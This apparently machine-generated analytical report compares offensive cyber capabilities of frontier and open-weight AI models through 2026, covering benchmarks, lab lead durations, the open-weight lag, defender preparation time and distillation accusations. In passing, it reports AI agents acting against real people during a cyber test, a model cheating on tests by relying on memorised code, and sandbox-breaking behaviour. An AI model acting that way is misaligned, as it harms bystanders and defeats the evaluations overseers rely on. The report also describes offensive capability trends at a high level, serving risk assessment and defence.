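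The trend lag between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is the time between the dates when the line reaches their scores. If we take three months for GPT-5.5, the line reaches its score in late July, about three and a half months before it reaches Mythos Preview's. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the intervals imply about a 90% chance that Mythos Preview was really ahead.

The index may slightly understate Mythos Preview's lead because Epoch left out its success on Cooling Tower, for which AISI had not published the average number of steps. On the other hand, many of the scores came from the labs themselves. Epoch attributes much of Mythos Preview's jump to ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench, which Anthropic created. The early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, which agrees with AISI's April results.

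Saturated benchmarks also hid the gap at first. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on two older benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, so they could not measure how much better it was. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) described the same problem across the field.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

A cyberattack requires finding a vulnerability in software and then developing an exploit to take advantage of it. Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber-ECI measure exploit development, so Epoch's seven-month figure applies mainly to that skill. When Epoch did its analysis in June, no unsaturated benchmark existed for finding vulnerabilities in source code.

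Epoch found in public records that the number of serious vulnerabilities for 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software. More searching with an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

Other evidence suggests that older models were already good at finding software flaws. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

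Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was probably a lower rate of false alarms and greater accuracy in judging which flaws were serious. That advantage could still save security teams a lot of work, but it is not enough to estimate how many months Anthropic was ahead in finding flaws.

### AISI's doubling times

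AISI also measures time horizons, as METR does. It labels each narrow task with the time a human expert would need, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. A lab whose best model has half the leader's horizon therefore has a trend lag of eight months by the first estimate and 4.7 months by the second.

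Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat even the faster trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take 23 months. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt, about half a year after Sonnet 4.5's release. This comparison exaggerates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time. But AISI agrees that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above its forecast.

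The trend before these two models seems fairly solid. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single earlier model is left out, and AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. The horizons of the newest models are much less certain. AISI had only a few timed attempts by human experts at the six longest tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved five of those six every time. It also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The narrow suite was therefore too easy to show which of the two labs was ahead, or by how much.

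### From Mythos 5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Epoch judged it modestly better than Mythos Preview. The best evidence on how Mythos 5 compares with later OpenAI models comes from CyScenarioBench, the security firm Irregular's test of long attacks. Irregular told Epoch that scores from different labs were comparable.

| Model | Lab | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
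|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

The Anthropic scores come from the company's launch post for Mythos 5, and the OpenAI scores come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed GPT-5.5, scored just below Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Astra then passed Mythos 5 by 22 percentage points. The test has only ten scenarios, so this gap is about two scenarios, but no other public result compares the two labs' models so directly.

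OpenAI seems to have made most of that gain in a single release, Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol found, at a similar or slightly lower cost per success. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category. OpenAI said that Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

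AISI could contribute less than usual at this point because it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in August, after AI agents acted against real people during a cyber test. The pause covered the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. AISI resumed most of its work at the end of that month, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

In November, Anthropic called Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. In the company's test on 1,829 already public vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An unnamed security firm said that every other frontier model it tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

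These results suggest progress at finding flaws, but they can't show that Anthropic had retaken the lead. The company's own test compared only two Anthropic models, and models may have seen published vulnerabilities in training. *GPT-6 Astra*, by noze, notes that OpenAI built an internal exploitation test partly to address the second problem.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had beaten its hardest cyber range in independent testing. The range is a more secure simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five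 hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Larger budgets or better tools could well improve them. But a setup error made the test easier by giving the models more access to the network than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's Windows protections, and nobody was defending the network.

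The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is far too large to be due to chance. Both Astra models scored 100%, so the range can separate them only by speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had not yet published results for other labs' models. If Mythos 5.2 also succeeds every time, Zero Energy will distinguish it from the Astra models only by speed and cost.

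### The record of cyber leaders

The table dates each change from the model's first release to outside users, even if only selected organisations had access.

| From | Strongest cyber model | Leading lab | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex | shared | similar results on AISI's narrow tasks | low |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | AISI's ranges and Epoch's Cyber-ECI | fairly high |
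| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | CyScenarioBench | fairly high |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | CyScenarioBench | moderate, with no comparable score for Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November | GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2 | unclear | no shared test | low |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2 | unclear | Zero Energy, for OpenAI's models only | low |

First place clearly passed from one lab to another only once, when OpenAI overtook Anthropic on 3 September. Anthropic had led for 149 days, or 210 if its lead began with Opus 4.6, which got further than its rivals on The Last Ones. OpenAI's lead lasted 67 days if Mythos 5.2 ended it. If not, it had lasted 91 days by 3 December.

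A less strict count gives up to five lead changes in eight months. It includes OpenAI's small advantage on expert tasks in April, Anthropic's return to the lead in May and a possible exchange of places in November. The April and May changes come from comparing GPT-5.5 with an outdated version of Mythos Preview, so they shouldn't count as changes in capability.

The answer also changes if we consider only generally available models. Among these, OpenAI took a clear lead on 23 April with GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, compared with 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap is much too large to be explained by the number of attempts.

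Anthropic forecast that rivals would need six to 18 months to catch up, but they took less time by any of these measures. GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview within weeks. GPT-6 Astra passed both the stronger version and Mythos 5 in just under five months.

### Cyber leads compared with general leads

Anthropic's cyber lead in 2026 was larger than its general lead. Mythos Preview was about level with GPT-5.5 Pro on the general ECI, so Anthropic had no clear general lead in April. On the Cyber-ECI, Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 by about three and a half months of progress.

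The cyber lead also lasted longer than Anthropic's general lead that summer, which lasted 86 days. GPT-6 Astra ended both leads on the same day. This suggests that a strong new general model can take first place in cyber too, and AISI regards cyber skill partly as a by-product of general improvements in reasoning, coding and autonomy.

There is little sign here that cyber leads are unusually short, but the evidence is a single completed lead. It lasted 149 days, which isn't unusual for general capability. Four of the 11 completed lab leads on ECI since 2023 lasted longer, all of them OpenAI's.

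## How soon do Chinese and open-weight models reach frontier cyber capability?

In 2026, open-weight models took roughly four to seven months to match the cyber skills of the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best closed models are all American and the strongest open-weight models tested came from Chinese labs, so these figures are also a fair guide to China's lag. By mid-October 2026, probably no open-weight model had matched the overall cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview had in April, although Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do some of the same things.

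### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, each possibly the strongest open-weight cyber model when it was released. The models made five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They also made ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI then looked for closed models with similar results and compared the release dates.

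| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match on narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Lag on narrow tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Result on The Last Ones | got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 | fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Lag on The Last Ones | just under 7 months | more than 7 months |
| Cost of a full-length range run | about $46 | $1.19 |

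The narrow-task result looks solid. GLM-5.2 performed on par with the February models at all four difficulty levels. Its closest matches were also the same when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task and used its full suite of 96 tasks.

AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. Better software around the model might fix the second problem but probably not the first.

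The open-weight models were much cheaper. A full-length range run with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 cost about $85, roughly 71 times as much as one with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro. These are estimates from the developers' list prices, although AISI ran the open models through other providers.

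AISI's figure for 2025, six to ten months, comes from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September of that year. Outsiders can't check it in the same detail. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models in the new study, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with different tests. It judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, and estimated a lag of six months in overall capability. In September 2025, by contrast, CAISI found that cybersecurity was one of the fields where Chinese models were furthest behind.

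AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before that jump. An open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview in early August if the lag had stayed at four months, or in early November if the lag had been seven months.

GLM-5.2 scored well below two American models in CAISI's tests. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack from a known flaw, it scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. On a set of 285 security puzzles, it scored 39%, compared with 71% and 66% for the two American models.

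### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2, and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In a joint preliminary assessment, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks but well below the newest American models:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | not given here |
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model reached the top level | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
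| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Finished The Last Ones | not given | 1 of 10 | up to 7 of 10 |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns points for each stage it reaches in exploiting a flaw. The top stage is running any code on the target, which would let an attacker take it over. Kimi K3 earned about a third of the points but never reached the top stage in 41 tasks, so its true rate of reaching it was probably below 7%. The leading models reached it about half the time.

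On the range, Kimi K3 lagged by roughly 3.3 to 5.3 months. It averaged 17 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for the first tested version of Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 came out 5.3 months after Opus 4.6 and 3.3 months after Mythos Preview. A one-step difference is small for ten attempts per model, so Kimi K3 may have been no better than Opus 4.6.

The joint assessment covered less than AISI's earlier study because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3. CAISI also calculated an overall cyber score for the model, but based it on ExploitBench alone, which covers only exploit development. The score has a wider interval than the other models' scores and doesn't measure Kimi K3's ability at other security work.

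### GLM-5.3 and Epoch's index

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026. At first it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company's own results, which eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported, differed sharply between finding flaws and exploiting them:

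| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (exploit tasks completed, six-hour limit) | 130 | 247 |

The tie on CyberGym is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%, almost the same as the other two, so the benchmark may not separate the strongest models well. On the two exploit tests, GLM-5.3 was far behind Mythos 5.

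Even so, GLM-5.3 was a large step up from Kimi K3 in exploit development. Anthropic's researchers also thought so. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model was strong at building complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview was. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for caution in releasing such models, so its assessment is not neutral. But Epoch AI's experiments support the main claim. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser.

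Epoch's broader measure puts GLM-5.3 further behind than these examples suggest. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the Cyber-ECI, Epoch's combined index of cyber benchmarks, and that it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the finding to 16 October and credits it to Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry. If they counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model was about as good as the leading American models of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview.

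The security firm Irregular found a longer lag, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). GLM-5.3 completed three of the firm's 13 multistage attack scenarios. Closed models had shown similar progress since GPT-5.2, released eight months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In a separate test, memorised code had helped in about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that Irregular examined.

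*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. That estimate isn't specific to cyber, but Irregular's finding suggests that the same problem exists there.

### Did the gap reopen?

Estimates of the gap were six to ten months in 2025, as little as four in June 2026, and six or seven by August. The estimates more likely differ because the tests differ than because the gap narrowed and then widened.

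The research firm Lyptus Research also estimated the lag by measuring the length of security tasks that models could complete. It found that open models were 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, and its newest closed models were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

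| Tester | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Lyptus Research | open models up to early 2026 | 5.7 |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 5 |
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | just under 7 |
| AISI and CAISI, The Last Ones | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3.3 to 5.3 |
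| Epoch AI, Cyber-ECI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Irregular, attack scenarios | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | about 8 |

AISI's two results for GLM-5.2 differ by almost three months, which is as much as the gap supposedly widened between June and August.

The dates also don't fit a real widening of the gap very well. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models released on 5 February, and Epoch's estimate puts GLM-5.3 at about the same level. If both measures were right and measured the same skills, GLM-5.3 would be hardly better than GLM-5.2. But GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, and Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3. Differences between testers can't plausibly explain the whole increase. Epoch's Cyber-ECI relies heavily on exploit development, where open-weight models have been weakest, so it probably gives them a longer lag than AISI's narrow tasks do.

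The method of counting adds to the difference, as it did for DeepSeek R1. Suppose GLM-5.3 was better than the February models but worse than Mythos Preview. On 14 August, when Axios reported the launch, its lag would be about 6.2 months counted from the February models, the best closed models it beat, or 4.2 months counted from Mythos Preview, the first closed model that was better.

The Last Ones offers the cleanest comparison over time because successive open-weight models ran it under the same token limit. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older. A month later, Kimi K3 at least roughly matched one 5.3 months older, so the lag on this test was still shrinking in July.

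The gap probably did narrow somewhat after 2025, and there is no good evidence that it has widened again when measured in months. Settling this would require running GLM-5.3 on AISI's narrow tasks or publishing Epoch's lag for GLM-5.2.

The score gap, however, widened in April, when Mythos Preview moved well beyond anything open-weight models could do. In July, Kimi K3 was still more than 11 steps behind the leaders on The Last Ones.

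Token budgets can also change the results considerably. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That gain equaled about ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus measured, a doubling every 5.7 months. Most estimates of the open-weight lag are shorter than ten months, so a cheap model with a large budget might compete with a newer model with a small one. But extra tokens don't always help, as GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 shows.

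### Evidence for a smaller gap

Some security specialists think open-weight models are closer than these lags suggest. The security company Hacktron ran eight models in its own software and counted how many of 15 known flaws in a web application each one found. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini concluded in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that open-weight models still trailed but the gap was narrow and closing fast. The maintainers published the fixes after the models' stated training cutoffs, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the flaws. But the test covered only 15 flaws in one small application, and Mythos Preview's advantage was already least clear in finding flaws.

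According to the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web cites this claim in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, but the headline goes further. CAISI's scores, on which GPT-5.5 did almost twice as well as GLM-5.2, don't support the headline.

The most serious challenge comes from the consulting firm Booz Allen. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen ranked 18 American and Chinese models on what it calls the Cyber Weapon Index. Each model's score is the average of two others. One measures how well it finds flaws in software without seeing the source code, and the other how far it gets in an attack on a live, defended company network. The table shows nine of the 18:

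| Rank | Model | Country | Finding flaws | Attacking the network | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | United States | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| 2 | Grok 4.5 | United States | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| 5 | Kimi K3 | China | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | China | 27 | 47 | 37 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| 8 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | United States | 23 | 45 | 34 |
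| 10 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 13 | 34 | 23 |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | United States | 0 | 27 | 13 |

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 slightly outperformed Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a better result than CAISI's tests would suggest. GLM-5.2 was one of only four models that ever gained full control of the network. Booz Allen concluded that American and Chinese models did not differ substantially.

Its own scores don't really support that conclusion. The nine American models average 38 and the nine Chinese ones average 19. That comparison is somewhat unfair to China, because the Chinese group includes several small or older models, but the best American model also scored more than twice as high as the best Chinese one. The index includes too few older American models to show when the frontier passed 38, so it can't be used to estimate the lag in months. Booz Allen's updated edition adds results for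 newer models, which supersede parts of this ranking.

The results on individual flaws fit the pattern in Z.ai's own scores. Booz Allen reports that American and Chinese models alike did almost perfectly at finding a flaw that its testers had planted in a small program, though that can't be true of every model, because eight of the 18 scored zero for finding flaws. Only Anthropic's best models found a genuine flaw in a large software library, and only Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The measured gap therefore depends on the difficulty of the test, ranging from none on easy flaws to very large on hard ones.

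Booz Allen's most important result is that Claude Sonnet rivalled Claude Mythos when the firm put it in an attack harness. The firm ran the ranked tests without a harness, so that the scores would reflect the models alone. The only Sonnet in that ranking is Sonnet 5, in 15th place.

If a harness could help GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as much as it helped Sonnet, attackers would not have to wait for a better open-weight model. Booz Allen suspects that this is already possible but did not test any Chinese or open-weight model with a harness. Sonnet may have gained more than other models would, perhaps because Anthropic trains it for long tasks with tools. It also had the most room to improve, because Mythos already took control of the network on every attempt when it started with stolen credentials.

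Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells cybersecurity and AI services to the American government. The same document urges the United States to invest faster in AI for attack and defence. The document also predicts that within six months most models will be able to carry out a complete attack. The harness result is plausible, since harnesses affect results in other tests too, but an independent tester should repeat it with open-weight models before anyone relies on it.

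### A first success and a reliable one

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it. If finishing once is enough, the lag was 3.3 months. But the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners had been using since April finished in six of ten attempts. Kimi K3 did not match that rate, so the lag in reaching it was still growing in July.

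A first success is partly luck. A model with a true success rate of 10% has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a model with a 5% rate has a 40% chance. Kimi K3's single success is compatible with any true rate from under 1% to about 45%. Two testers running identical tests could therefore easily date the first success to different models.

Reliability takes longer because a long attack can fail at many points. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has the same chance of passing each of the nine milestones in The Last Ones, and that the milestones are independent. To finish 10% of the time, it needs about a 77% chance at each milestone, because 0.77 to the ninth power is about 0.1. To finish 60% of the time, it needs about 94%, which means cutting its failure rate at each milestone from 23% to 6%.

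CAISI's general scale gives a rough idea of how long such an improvement takes. Going from 77% to 94% multiplies the odds of success by about five, or 280 points on the scale. The American frontier rose by about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and at that rate the improvement would take about five months. This is only an illustration, because the scale covers more than cyber and real milestones differ in difficulty. Closed models improved much faster, from no successes with Opus 4.6 in February to six in ten with Mythos Preview in April.

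Which of the two dates matters depends on how much a failed attempt hurts the attacker. At a 10% success rate, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. If each attempt cost $46, as AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, the total would be about $1,000. An attacker who could try many poorly defended targets would need only a model that succeeds occasionally. Against a company that notices intruders, early failures would alert the defenders, so the attacker would need a much more reliable model.

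### The time defenders have

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor their models, block some requests and ban users. They can't control how people use a comparable model that anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw the copies. AISI therefore describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar models.

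Anthropic designed the limited release of Mythos Preview around this idea. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. They started on 7 April, about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Organisations outside the programme had less time, because they had to wait for a generally available model or for the partners' repairs.

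Defenders can't spend the whole lag looking for flaws, because they must also write fixes and get users to install them before attackers can exploit the flaws. If the lag is four months and writing and installing a fix takes three, only flaws found in the first month are fixed in time. With a seven-month lag, defenders have four months to search.

Publishing a fix can help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. Ament and colleagues tested this with Firefox, whose developer, Mozilla, publishes some security fixes before delivering them to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. It did not need to find the flaws itself, so its weakness at the hardest kinds of search did not protect users. Delivering updates faster would help, whatever the lag between models.

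The window also differs by attacker. A criminal has to wait until Z.ai or Moonshot publishes a model's weights. Someone with access inside a Chinese lab could use the model earlier, so the public lag may overstate the time defenders have against a Chinese state attacker. Many criminals, however, don't need a frontier model. The security writer Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic attackers still do well with flaws that have been public for years, and won't do extra work unless they have to.

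Defenders benefit from open-weight models too. Hacktron tested them partly because closed models sometimes refuse legitimate security work, and a company can run an open-weight model without sending its code to anyone else.

In October 2026, developers disclosed an unusual number of critical vulnerabilities in a short time, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) saw this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thought the strain on emergency security teams could be a sign that the system was working, as more people searched for flaws and repaired them. Disclosures would rise whether defenders were using their preparation time well or running out of it, so the rise alone can't show which is happening.

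## What makes a lead shrink, last or grow?

A lead measured in months grows when the follower improves more slowly than the leader and shrinks when the follower improves faster. Chinese labs have much less computing power than their American rivals but have mostly kept pace since 2023, with an average lag of seven months on Epoch AI's index. They save time by learning from what the leaders have already done. In late 2026, American companies made this harder, and the US government restricted the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. At least one major Chinese model is already late.

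### A formula for the lag

Suppose that the leader's score rises by gL points a year and the follower's by gF, and that the follower starts with a lag of L0 years. The follower's score is then where the leader's was L0 years ago, which is gL × L0 points below the leader's current score. Over the next t years the leader gains gL × t points and the follower gains gF × t, so the gap becomes gL × L0 + (gL − gF) × t. Dividing by gL, the points the leader gains in a year, turns the gap back into a lag:

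L(t) = L0 + (1 − gF/gL)t

The American frontier has been rising by about 14 ECI points a year. If Chinese models gained 12 points a year, their lag would grow by about 1.7 months every year (1 − 12/14 of a year). A seven-month lag would become 8.7 months after one year and 10.4 after two. If both gained points at the same rate, the lag would stay at seven months. To close it in two years, Chinese models would have to gain about 18 points a year.

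The formula assumes steady rates. When the leader's speed changes, matched-model lag reacts late because it compares the follower with the leader's past. Suppose the follower is seven months behind and the leader suddenly doubles its pace to 28 points a year, while the follower continues at 14. For the next seven months, the follower passes through scores that the leader reached before the change, so the lag stays at seven months. It then grows by half a month every month. By the time it starts to grow, the score gap has already doubled from about 8 points to 16, so the score gap is the better measure to check first for a sudden change at the frontier.

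### Learning from the leader

A lab that tries something new has to pay for the attempts that fail. Its followers already know that it can be done, and often roughly how.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a lab with little computing power to catch up. It can innovate faster than the leaders, copy their innovations, or train on data that their models generate. Only the first could take it past the frontier, although catching up by the other two would make it easier to overtake later. Epoch adds that a technique narrows the gap only if it helps the trailing lab more than the leaders. If two labs both become twice as efficient, the one with ten times the computing power keeps its tenfold advantage.

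Open publication helps Chinese labs in particular. Most release their weights and code, and Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that this lets China innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, the blogger aiproem gives one account of how this works. DeepSeek releases a strong base model, and other Chinese labs close most of the remaining gap through post-training, the later stage that refines particular skills. If that is right, only one Chinese lab has to pay for the most expensive step.

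But Western labs can download the same models. The American startup Thinking Machines trained its own base model for Inkling but used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the next stage of training, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

Methods also spread when people change jobs. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that a valuable research secret may be only a few sentences long, and that researchers often carry them between employers in their heads. Researchers can move most easily between American labs, which probably helps to explain why a single lab's lead is so much shorter than the United States' lead. Secrets can also be stolen. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how the company develops its technology.

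A capability also becomes cheaper to reproduce as methods improve. Z.ai claims that a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. Leaders can use similar savings to build something better, so by Epoch's condition, falling costs shorten the lag only if the follower benefits more.

### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the original version, from 2015, the weaker model learned to match the probabilities that the stronger one gave to each possible answer. Companies don't show customers those probabilities, so labs now train on ordinary answers instead, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Labs routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its small Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. The dispute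 is over companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use.

On 8 September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation of distillation so far, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and had used networks of resellers to get around regional bans. The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy and said it made development significantly faster and cheaper, but did not estimate how many months it saved.

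The document says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The stated period must be wrong for at least these two models, even allowing for the updates DeepSeek made to its own models after R1 came out in January 2025.

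The agencies also alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Unless Moonshot had earlier access to Fable 5, it had enough time to refine a model with that data but surely not to build one of K3's size.

China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusations as a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Beijing also pointed out that many AI companies use distillation, The Korea Times reported. Moonshot had already said in July that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. That offers another explanation for K3's performance, but a company could both improve its architecture and distil.

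There is good evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. Reuters journalists concluded this after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. How much this training helps them is much less certain.

### How much distillation contributes

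In its first count, in February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese labs had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Interconnects estimated that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, and compared that with the 20 billion tokens of example answers used to train Olmo 3, an open American model. It thought DeepSeek's share was too small to matter.

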